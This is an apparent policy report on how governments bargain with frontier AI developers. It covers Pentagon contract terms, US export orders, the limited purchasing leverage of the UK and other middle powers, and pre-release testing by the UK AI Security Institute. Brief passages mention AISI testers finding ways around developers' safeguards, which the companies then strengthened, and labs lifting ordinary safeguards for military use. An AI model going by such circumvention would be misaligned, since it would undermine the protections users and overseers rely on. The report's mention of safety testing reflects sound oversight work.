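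The three developers that signed all had other interests that the government could affect. xAI's owner depends on government launch contracts, Google was fighting antitrust cases, and OpenAI needed support for its data centers. But Anthropic also needs chips, power and permits, and it refused to sign. With only four companies, differences in their leaders' beliefs could easily explain which ones signed.

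Antitrust pressure does not explain Google's acceptance of the Pentagon's terms well, because one of the government's most serious threats had weakened by then. In September 2025, seven months before Google signed the classified agreement, a judge declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google still faced a separate case over its advertising business.

Anthropic's behavior after June is better evidence against the idea that fear of the government's wider powers decides every contract. The government had just switched off the company's best product, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It cooperated with Commerce on security but still did not give the Pentagon the term it wanted. Microsoft, which has far more federal business, had backed Anthropic in court. Both companies should have been more cautious if that fear decided every contract.

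Fear also gives a company reason to sign only if signing makes it safer. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, but its contract did not spare it from pressure. In June, at the administration's request, it limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. OpenAI did receive a request before a general release, while Anthropic received an immediate order after one, so better relations may have helped. The difference could also be due to timing, since OpenAI had two weeks to learn from Anthropic's experience.

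The closest historical case is the Clipper chip, when the government offered AT&T an order for telephones while controlling which encryption products companies could export. Apart from the Pentagon's threats to Anthropic, nothing as explicit is publicly known to have happened to an AI developer. Officials could privately tie purchases to their other powers, and a company that gave in would have little reason to reveal it. They may not need to, because after June every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market in an evening.

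## What middle powers gain from buying American AI

The UK has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none is legally binding or commits the UK to buying anything. Even on a generous estimate, its government's yearly spending on frontier AI equals about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue. Ten such countries buying together might get terms that one country alone could not. They would still have to worry about the US government, which in September 2026 asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

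### What the UK's agreements promise

The UK is a middle power, a country with a substantial economy but no leading frontier AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but it belongs to an American company, and its agreement names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the other party.

Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) acted for the UK in all three. The agreements also cover work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

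| Developer | Date | Public services and industry | Work with AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Explore AI for online government services | Continue joint research |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Look for uses across government, and perhaps sites for data centers | Possibly start a program for sharing technical information |
| Google | December 2025 | Explore a Gemini offer for departments | Give AISI priority access to frontier models |

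DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly a list of subjects to explore. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is broader, but most of its specific plans are things the two sides "may" do.

Google promised the most. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company offers AISI "priority technical access" to its models and gives British scientists priority access to its latest research tools. It will also try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The agreement lasts 36 months and creates no financial commitments.

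It also states that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google when it competes for government contracts, so the UK can't openly offer contracts in return for early access to models. Google may still hope that cooperation will lead to sales, since the same document mentions a possible "Gemini for Government" offer.

Other countries have signed similar documents. The Australian Government (2026) published one with Anthropic in April, which sets out their intention to work together on Australia's National AI Plan.

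### What the UK has bought

Anthropic says the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice on finding work. The announcement gives no contract value. Jackson (2025) reports in *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* that OpenAI's GPT-4o powered Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants, when the government launched it in January 2025. Contracts Finder (2026), an official database, lists £700,000 for six months of AI coding assistants for public sector engineers. The money went to a reseller, Softcat, and the contract covers a range of products, so any one developer received less.

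The UK government doesn't publish how much it spends on frontier AI. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found that poor data on digital spending stops the government from making informed decisions. A buyer that doesn't know how much it spends with a supplier will find it hard to use that spending as leverage.

*UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts 554 AI contracts worth about £1.6 billion that British public bodies awarded in 2026 up to October. This is the best available figure, but it covers AI of every kind, and very little of the money seems to have gone directly to frontier developers. The ten largest suppliers since 2018 include the consultancy KPMG, the construction company Hochtief and Microsoft, which won a £1 billion supercomputer contract. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on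 the list. The tenth supplier has won £111 million, so each of the three must have won less than that in nearly nine years, leaving aside sales through resellers and cloud providers.

If a tenth of the 2026 total, or £160 million, pays for frontier models, and the UK spends it all in one year with a single developer, that developer receives about $210 million at $1.30 to the pound. Assuming one year and one developer probably overstates the UK's importance, because contracts often last several years and the government buys from several developers.

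| Purchase | Amount a year | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding assistants contract | $1.8 million | 0.003% | 0.004% |
| The UK's assumed spending | $210 million | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Ten countries spending the same | $2.1 billion | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| The ten-country total split among four developers | $525 million each | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The UK's share is also likely to shrink. Its AI awards doubled in value between 2024 and 2025 and were about a third higher again by October 2026, but Anthropic's annualized revenue grew roughly sevenfold in the first nine months of 2026.

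The UK also often buys AI without making suppliers compete. *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (Good Law Project, 2026) reports that public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts without competition since Labour came to power, including many with American companies. The group campaigns against what it sees as misuse of public money, and its own figures show that the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the dataset. Buying quickly can make sense for a small contract, but hundreds of small purchases give the UK less influence over a developer than one large purchase would.

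### What ten countries could get by buying together

Pooling helps because a developer often has to pay for a change only once, however many customers want it. Suppose each country spends $210 million a year with Anthropic, and leaving would cost each country $50 million. At the 44% margin PitchBook estimated, Anthropic would lose $92 million in profit if one country left.

| Countries prepared to leave | Anthropic's loss | The countries' loss | Predicted concession under an even split |
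|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $92 million | $50 million | $21 million |
| 4 | $370 million | $200 million | $85 million |
| 5 | $462 million | $250 million | $106 million |
| 10 | $924 million | $500 million | $212 million |

If all ten members want a change that would cost Anthropic $100 million, none can get it alone, but they can get it together if at least five would really leave. Anthropic might try to find out which members don't value the change enough to leave, and offer them separate discounts.

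A pool of ten governments that already use the developers' products would probably also have to commit to a fixed volume or agree to exclude any developer that refused its terms. American agencies got large discounts through OneGov without guaranteeing any purchases, but the sellers hoped to win customers who had never used their products. No group of middle powers is publicly known to have bought frontier AI through such a pool.

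Developers have other reasons to want these governments as customers. A hospital or bank may feel safer choosing a model that its own government uses. Developers also want to grow abroad. *OpenAI and UK government form partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) describes the UK as one of OpenAI's top three markets for paid subscribers and for developers who build on its models. But OpenAI already had those customers when it signed the agreement, so it evidently didn't need a large government contract to reach them.

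Governments can also offer data that developers can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's agreement mentions British "data assets", and Google's agreement proposes work on datasets for subjects such as fusion energy. A private hospital or laboratory could make a similar offer, so bundling data with a purchase counts as purchasing leverage. But this leverage is hard to use. Google's agreement rules out processing personal data without a separate agreement, and health records, perhaps the most valuable data a government holds, are also among the most sensitive.

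### How the UK lost early access to models and got it back

Developers have voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models before release since the government set it up in 2023. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports a second refusal within a month.

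On September 24, it became public that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico interview in which a senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first and gave as one reason, "Because they're American companies".

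Anthropic had a research partnership with AISI and was working on the GOV.UK assistant, yet it appears to have followed the White House's request. Another export order like the one in June could have cost it far more than any British contract was worth.

The UK regained access within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep testing models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

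There is no public sign that the UK threatened to stop buying from any AI developer. Threatening Anthropic would also have targeted the wrong party, because the company had already said it was working with the US government to give international partners access to Mythos 5.1. The UK needed to persuade the US government, and officials there who had tried to exclude Anthropic from their own contracts might not have worried about it losing a British one.

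Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about any outcome. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes a similar point. It lists the lack of a legal power to demand access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy. A law granting that power would give the UK authority over companies that sell there, but it would not settle what Anthropic should do if Washington ordered the opposite.

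The same problem could eliminate the leverage of a ten-country purchase. Suppose the US government dislikes the change the ten countries want, and making it would raise the chance of a six-month export order by ten percentage points. If the order would cost Anthropic $2.2 billion in profit, the expected cost of complying is $220 million, slightly more than the entire concession the pool could otherwise obtain.

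### What middle powers hold besides money

Their strongest power over developers is probably their ability to regulate their own markets. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, more than twice the profit the company would lose if all ten countries stopped buying. France and Germany share this power through the EU, while the UK would have to rely on its own laws.

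Even a country acting alone can put more revenue at risk as a regulator than as a customer. If the UK accounted for 5% of OpenAI's revenue, for instance, that would be $2.5 billion a year, about 12 times the assumed government spending. But British companies and their staff use those products every day, so blocking them would also hurt the UK. A threat to block them is more believable when the government wants something fairly cheap, such as a safety report, than when it wants a model redesigned.

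| Asset | Could a private organization use it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules | No | Blocking a product also hurts local users |
| Electricity and sites | Partly, but it could not refuse planning permission | Developers can build in another country |
| Chip-making equipment | A manufacturer could refuse to sell, but only a government can ban exports | It affects the whole industry |
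| Testing expertise | Yes | The US has its own testers |

Electricity and land are useful in bargaining because developers are short of computing power. OpenAI's agreement raises the possibility of the company joining the UK's AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centers. A country could offer a site in return for, say, computing power reserved for its own researchers. But it would have to compete with every other place that has spare electricity, and once the data center was running, the government would also have jobs and tax revenue to protect.

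The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government controls their export. Withholding the machines would eventually hurt every frontier developer, but it would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the US first. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government a way to retaliate. The Netherlands could withhold them in a serious trade conflict, but that would be far too drastic for a dispute over the terms of an AI subscription.

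The UK has tried harder to build testing expertise than any other asset. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, part of a package of about £600 million for protection against AI risks, according to 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's reporting. Developers have a reason to cooperate with AISI because it can find problems before the public does, but that reason is weaker if American testers can find the same problems.

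The package also included a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts government funding and company commitments at up to £300 million, of which £100 million is public money. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two developers are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to models.

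The credits are worth more than the UK's assumed yearly spending on frontier AI, although they cost the companies less than their face value. If the companies earn a 44% margin on ordinary sales, £200 million of credits would cost them about £112 million. They may want scientific results, goodwill or future customers, and it isn't clear which matters most. The credits will also make British scientists more dependent on American models.

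Middle powers can combine this expertise more easily than their budgets. In May 2026 Australia and the UK agreed to share information on AI risks and the best ways to test models, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Neither country has to give up control of its purchasing to do this, and Australia's new institute can learn from the UK's.

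### Open-weight and domestic alternatives

If a country loses access to American models, or wants to threaten to stop using them, its main alternatives are to run an open-weight model or buy from a domestic company.

Open-weight models are now fairly close to the best closed ones. AISI found that on cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The gap can vary by task, so these results don't show how well open-weight models would handle tax advice or medical records. But a government that was satisfied with American models last spring could probably do much of the same work with an open-weight model today.

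Whether this is cheaper depends mainly on how busy the computers are. Suppose a government rents eight AI chips for $24 an hour in total and they produce 5,000 tokens a second:

*5,000 × 3,600 = 18 million tokens an hour*

*$24 ÷ 18 = $1.33 per million tokens*

If the chips are busy only a tenth of the time, the cost rises to $13.30 per million output tokens. That is still below the $25 that Anthropic charged for its Opus models in June, but the government would also have to pay for engineers and security tests. The chip price and speed are invented, and a larger model would produce fewer tokens per second. A shared national service that was busy all day could save a lot, while a single department with occasional users might save nothing.

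An open-weight model still has to run on somebody's computers, and nearly every British public body depends on American cloud providers, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). If the UK ran a Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud, it would depend on Chinese developers for the next version and on an American company to keep the current one running.

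Canada and France have backed domestic AI companies. In August 2025 the Canadian government signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto developer, to look for uses of its models in the public service. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from the Paris company Mistral on French-controlled infrastructure. Neither company competes with the leading American developers at the frontier, but a military office that needs to summarize documents may care more about having a supplier the US government can't cut off than having the best model.

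The UK started later and on a smaller scale. *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026) describes a program that buys research from British companies and lets them keep their intellectual property. *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Arondite received £3.1 million for AI that can adapt to difficult frontline conditions, and Doubleword received £2 million to reduce the cost of running models on British infrastructure. Doubleword's work could make open-weight models a better fallback, but neither contract pays for a British rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

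The UK could not afford such a rival from its current budget. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the whole plan at £1.1 billion, about 0.2% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. After the June export order, members of Parliament warned that foreign powers could cut off British access, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) argued that the UK should build more of its own technology. The cloud analyst David Linthicum expected some foreign customers to gradually move to domestic products, but Roytburg noted that Europe had no real alternative to the American ones.

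A good fallback does more to protect a country from bad terms than to win it good ones. Suppose leaving Anthropic would cost the UK $150 million without a usable open-weight model and $50 million with one. If the two sides evenly split the losses they avoid by staying together, the UK would concede $29 million in the first case and gain $21 million in the second. Even if leaving cost nothing, the UK could expect to gain only $46 million, half the profit Anthropic would lose. Moving purchases to a domestic supplier reduces that figure because the UK then has less spending to withdraw from American developers.

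### Whether any middle power has changed a term or a model

Governments have obtained some changes in where developers store and process data. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that British business customers would be able to keep their data in the UK and that the Ministry of Justice would give ChatGPT to about 2,500 staff. A month earlier, OpenAI and the German software company SAP had announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run on a cloud operated by an SAP subsidiary.

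Government demand probably helped in both cases. But many private companies also want their data stored locally, and OpenAI had already offered this in other markets, so neither change is clearly a concession. Neither required OpenAI to alter how its models behave. Google's proposed curriculum version of Gemini would change what a model does, but only for schools in England, and the company has promised only to try.

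AISI has had more effect on the products that everyone uses. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they had strengthened their safeguards after AISI's testers found ways around them. The companies made these changes willingly because they also wanted the flaws fixed, and AISI would probably have had much less success with a change that cost them sales. The UK got the changes by giving the developers useful information. There is no public evidence that a middle power has changed an American frontier model by buying it.

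## When AI developers comply, resist or leave

Companies complied in eight of the 13 cases compared below, resisted in three and left in two. Revenue share explains few of these choices, because the deal was nearly always a small part of the company's business. Fear of sovereign power best explains compliance in cases where refusing would have broken the law. Since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, several companies have sought more military work, and there is little public evidence that others have avoided it.

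### The cases side by side

The table uses the same terms as the bargaining comparison. Percentages show actual spending, or the contract ceiling where spending is unknown, as a share of the company's annual revenue. The last column is a judgment.

| Case | Direct revenue | Indirect exposure | Sovereign power in play | Refusal gains | Replacement cost | Response | Who got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
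| Dow, napalm, 1965–69 | Under 0.5% | None known | None known | Fewer boycotts | Low | Complied | Government |
| Intel, military chips, 1979 | About 2% | None known | Secrecy rules | Freedom to sell its designs | High | Left | Intel |
| Radio maker, Gulf War | One order | None known | Criminal penalties | Less legal risk | High in wartime | Resisted | Both, through Japan |
| AT&T, Clipper chip, 1992–93 | $9 million planned | None known | Export licenses | None known | Not at issue | Complied | Government, briefly |
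| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | 0.01% | None known | None known | Calmer staff | Moderate | Left | Google's staff, though Maven continued |
| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | Up to $480 million | None known | None known | Calmer staff | Unknown | Complied | Government |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, $1 offers, 2025 | Almost nothing at first | None known | None used | None known | Low at first | Complied | Both |
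| Anthropic, Pentagon terms, 2026 | 0.7% | Billions of dollars | Security designation, threat to compel supply | New users, staff support | Seven-month removal | Resisted | Neither fully |
| OpenAI, Pentagon terms, 2026 | Under 1% | Unknown | Anthropic's example | Fewer lost users | High | Complied, with some limits | Mostly the government |
| Google, Pentagon terms, 2026 | 0.03% | Unknown | Anthropic's example, antitrust cases | Staff support | Lower | Complied | Government |
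| Software sellers, GSA clause, 2026 | Varies | None known | Penalties for false claims | Lower compliance costs | High if many refused | Resisted | Mostly the sellers |
| Anthropic, export order, 2026 | None | Not at issue | Export ban | None known | Not at issue | Complied | Government |
| Anthropic, British testing, 2026 | 0.3% (generous estimate) | None known | Possible US export controls | None known | High for the UK | Followed the US request | The US, then the UK |

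### Revenue share and how badly a company needs the customer

Among companies whose dependence on a government varies widely, those that sell more to it seem to comply more. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) describe two studies of this in *The External Control of Organizations*. In one, Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in an area it wanted to develop. In the other, American defense contractors that depended more on government sales replied more positively to women seeking jobs, which the researchers used as a sign of willingness to follow affirmative action laws.

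Two contractors fit this pattern in March 2026. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, which gets 73% of its sales from the US government, said it would follow the administration's direction and use other models. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects.

However, the two companies also differed in how much complying would affect them. Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on any single AI supplier. Axios reported that Microsoft asked a court to suspend the measures, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to change products and contracts immediately.

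Revenue share is a much worse explanation for the cases in the table. Intel had the largest known share of revenue at stake and declined the work. Google's share was tiny both times, yet it left in 2018 and signed in 2026.

Pfeffer and Salancik's wider account, resource dependence theory, separates how much a company sells to a customer from how badly it needs that customer. According to Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008), they call a resource critical if an organization would struggle to function without it, even if it makes up a very small part of the organization's needs or costs. The same test applies to a market for what the organization sells.

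The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue in February 2026 and about 0.7% of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion budget request for autonomy and AI. Anthropic could easily manage without the Pentagon, but the Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude. The order to military contractors threatened the computing power Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, which was far more critical to the company than the Pentagon's money.

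The theory is less useful for predicting what a company will do. Nienhüser points out that it lists possible responses to pressure but has no systematic account of when a company will choose each one. It does predict that a company that gives in will face further demands, because others take the first success as a sign that pressure works. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and was asked in June to limit the release of a new model. That fits the prediction, but the export order on Anthropic's models is a more likely cause of the June request.

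### Whether the buyer has another supplier

*Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces one organization's power over another to control of something the other values and can't get elsewhere. Both sides can have this power at once. For example, General Motors needed the car bodies that Fisher Body made, and Fisher needed General Motors as its main customer. Organizations usually reduce their dependence by finding alternatives, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic.

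Competition among developers explains differences in contract terms better than it explains which developers refuse. OpenAI got more limits into its contract than Google, which signed when the Pentagon had more suppliers. Competition also helps explain why civilian agencies got chat assistants for $1 or less. In the GSA case, agencies could have replaced one seller that rejected the clause, but not all the sellers if they had all rejected it.

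The explanation does not fit the dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon had no ready replacement for Claude and still would not make an exception. An investor quoted in Upstarts Media's *A Startup's Guide To The Anthropic Vs. Pentagon Showdown* said "no one wants to switch, because Claude is the best". A senior official admitted that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

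The same Axios report suggests a reason, since one source acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Suppose, to use invented figures, that replacing Claude cost the Pentagon $60 million and the "any lawful use" term was worth $30 million with each of the four developers. An exception for Anthropic alone would have cost $30 million, so the Pentagon should have agreed to it. But if the other three had then demanded the same exception, the total cost would have been $120 million, twice the cost of replacing Claude. A buyer can therefore sensibly accept a loss in one dispute to protect its position in several others.

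### Staff, customers and the threat to leave

Google left Project Maven because of pressure from staff, and OpenAI probably revised its surveillance clause mostly because of pressure from users. But Dow kept making napalm despite protests, Microsoft kept its headset contract, and Google signed the Pentagon's terms in 2026 over its employees' objections.

The economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice helps explain the difference. People unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Hirschman later recalled arguing in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that voice can complement exit, and sometimes replace it, as a way to get a failing business or public service to recover. Complaints tend to carry more weight when the people making them could leave and would be hard to replace. Loyalty can help by keeping people in place long enough to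 complain.

Google's employees protested both times, but their threat to leave was weaker in 2026, when fewer are known to have quit. OpenAI's users could leave in seconds, and uninstalls of ChatGPT surged. The number of protesters therefore seems to matter less than how many people might leave and what the company would lose if they did.

A supplier that objects to a government's terms can leave or stay and argue. Google left Project Maven, while Anthropic stayed and argued for its usage limits. When a government punishes suppliers for arguing, other companies with similar doubts have more reason to keep quiet or never bid.

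### Fear of what else a government can do

Sovereign power best explains why Anthropic complied with the export order and AT&T with the Clipper plan. It may also explain why Anthropic agreed to the White House's request to withhold a model from British testers. Fear of sovereign power doesn't explain why Intel declined military work or why Google left Maven, since neither company is known to have faced a threat. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic refused in February, despite facing the most severe threats in the table.

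Anthropic may have responded differently in the two cases because the kind of pressure was different. Breaking the export order would have been a crime, whereas Anthropic could legally refuse a contract term and fight the punishment in court. A punishment that can be fought in court gives a wealthy company with good lawyers time to resist. Criminal law can also drive a seller away, as it did with the Gulf War radios.

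None of the four explanations takes account of how much a company dislikes the demand. In under a year, Anthropic sold Claude to agencies for $1, dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, refused to drop the last two, and changed Fable 5 to satisfy the Commerce Department. Its leaders and beliefs changed little during that time, while the demands varied widely.

This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a demand was unacceptable is that the company refused it. There is earlier evidence for Anthropic, because its usage policy for the Pentagon had always included the two limits. It is harder to know how much OpenAI and Google disliked the terms they accepted.

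### What the public cases leave out

Thirteen cases are too few to separate causes that often occur together, and several involve the same company. The table also includes only cases that became public, usually through a protest, a lawsuit or a leak. If companies accept 90 of a government's 100 demands, the true refusal rate is 10%. But if the public learns of all ten refusals and only ten of the acceptances, the rate appears to be 50%.

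Axios reported that by February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for use on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, as part of their agreements with the department. This substantial concession drew far less attention than Anthropic's refusal.

Refusals can also go unnoticed, because a company can decline to bid or blame a lack of staff, as Google did when it left the drone swarm contest. Some apparent compliance may be partial. Nienhüser notes that an organization can avoid a demand by appearing to have already met it.

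### The argument over contracts as AI policy

Axios argues that the Pentagon has become a center of AI policy. As the federal government's largest technology buyer, it can write its own rules into contracts while Congress debates what rules to set, and the Pentagon's rules may spread beyond the military. GSA's March draft supports this view, because it borrowed the Pentagon's idea of "any lawful" use.

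But GSA dropped that term after sellers objected, and a developer can often limit a contract's effects by making a separate version for the government. Axios also cites Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who argues that the administration regulates AI by other means, including trade restrictions, immigration controls and government stakes in companies. Most of these measures don't depend on buying AI.

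Tillipman accepts that the US is regulating AI by contract but thinks contracts are badly suited to the job. They bind only the parties that sign them, and the public has no say in their terms. As with OpenAI's agreement, a supplier can often object only after the government has used the model, and its complaint may take months or years to resolve.

Contracts can limit how the government uses AI even when Congress does not act. Anthropic's restrictions applied to the Pentagon for more than a year without a new law. But the Pentagon then replaced Anthropic with suppliers that accepted weaker limits, which supports Tillipman's point that such protections don't last.

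Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, says a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how to fight a war. Wildeford takes this concern seriously in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, noting that forces in the field need predictable, fully available tools.

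Wildeford replies that the government's reaction was disproportionate for a contract negotiation, and that some uses are unreliable whatever the contract allows. The Pentagon also knew about Anthropic's limits when it started using Claude.

Anthropic's supporters mostly accept that the government could have stopped buying from the company. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that backed Anthropic in court, agrees that the government can refuse to contract with companies that won't meet its terms, but objects to a boycott that reaches beyond the contract and limits which AI products other agencies can use. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about what the government may do to a supplier whose terms it has rejected.

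TechNet and three other technology trade associations warn in a court brief that such punishment will drive suppliers away. They point out that Congress has told agencies for more than 30 years to buy commercial products where they can. That approach relies on companies expecting that a dispute over terms won't escalate. If an agency can turn such a dispute into a security finding, they argue, companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. Sam Altman gave the Pentagon a similar warning about its relations with the technology industry, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

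The September ruling strengthened this concern. CCIA, one of the four associations, explains that the majority judged the risk by what Anthropic does, not by its reasons. Judge Henderson objected that a contractor would then count as a risk just because it was willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. The best answer to her objection is that a tool that stops working in combat is dangerous whatever the supplier's motive. But this argument applies to military systems, and is weaker when the supplier has stated its limits in advance and the Pentagon has time to plan around them.

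The D.C. Circuit listed 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one, from Thayer, for the government. Anthropic's side organized more support in the case, but many of the companies and groups behind the briefs also had an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers.

### Whether the dispute drove suppliers away

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said in The McDowell News' *Pentagon, tech industry at odds* that other suppliers might become more compliant to avoid the same treatment, or might stay out of government work altogether.

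Both could happen, to different companies. If the ban on contractors' business would have cost Anthropic $5 billion in annual sales, even a 2% chance of the ban each year would cancel out the maximum possible profit from the Pentagon agreement, leaving aside future contracts.

A developer that would accept any lawful use has little reason to expect a ban, so it would still find the same agreement attractive. Punishment may therefore mainly discourage suppliers that are likely to object. The Pentagon could end up with as many suppliers as before, but fewer that would question how it uses their products.

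The best evidence so far is of companies seeking more work. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) reported in April that small defense AI companies were getting calls from generals and investors. Smack Technologies, which has 19 employees, had built a prototype for the Marine Corps that cuts months of operational planning to about 15 minutes. Progress had stalled, but within weeks of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Marines were asking how quickly they could use it. The company's co-founder said the schedule had moved forward by more than a year.

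Another company, EdgeRunner AI, had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. The military also told the company it could get approval to handle secret data in three months, a process that normally takes at least 18. Its chief executive suspected that the dispute had sped up the contract but said he couldn't prove it. Both companies benefit from appearing to be in demand. They also already wanted military work, so their experience is better evidence of the Pentagon's search for suppliers than of a change in their willingness to sell.

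The eight companies that had agreed to classified use by May are stronger evidence, because most of them had large commercial businesses to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to new terms with civilian agencies that autumn, so even the company the government had punished wanted federal customers.

There is much less evidence of companies staying away. Digital Watch's *Pentagon AI dispute raises concerns for startups* describes a debate about whether start-ups will now hesitate to seek defense contracts, but doesn't identify any that turned one down. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* predicted that companies with mostly private customers might give up the Pentagon's business to keep using Claude. The contractors known to have made a choice, including Lockheed and the start-ups backed by J2 Ventures, instead dropped Claude from their defense work. Few had to choose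 between using Claude anywhere in their business and working for the Pentagon, because the court suspended the broader ban after 27 days.

Any lasting reluctance may take years to appear. The appeals court ruled only in September, and Anthropic is still trying to overturn the decision. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A business that decides not to bid for this reason rarely announces it, so the first sign may be fewer bidders in later contract competitions.
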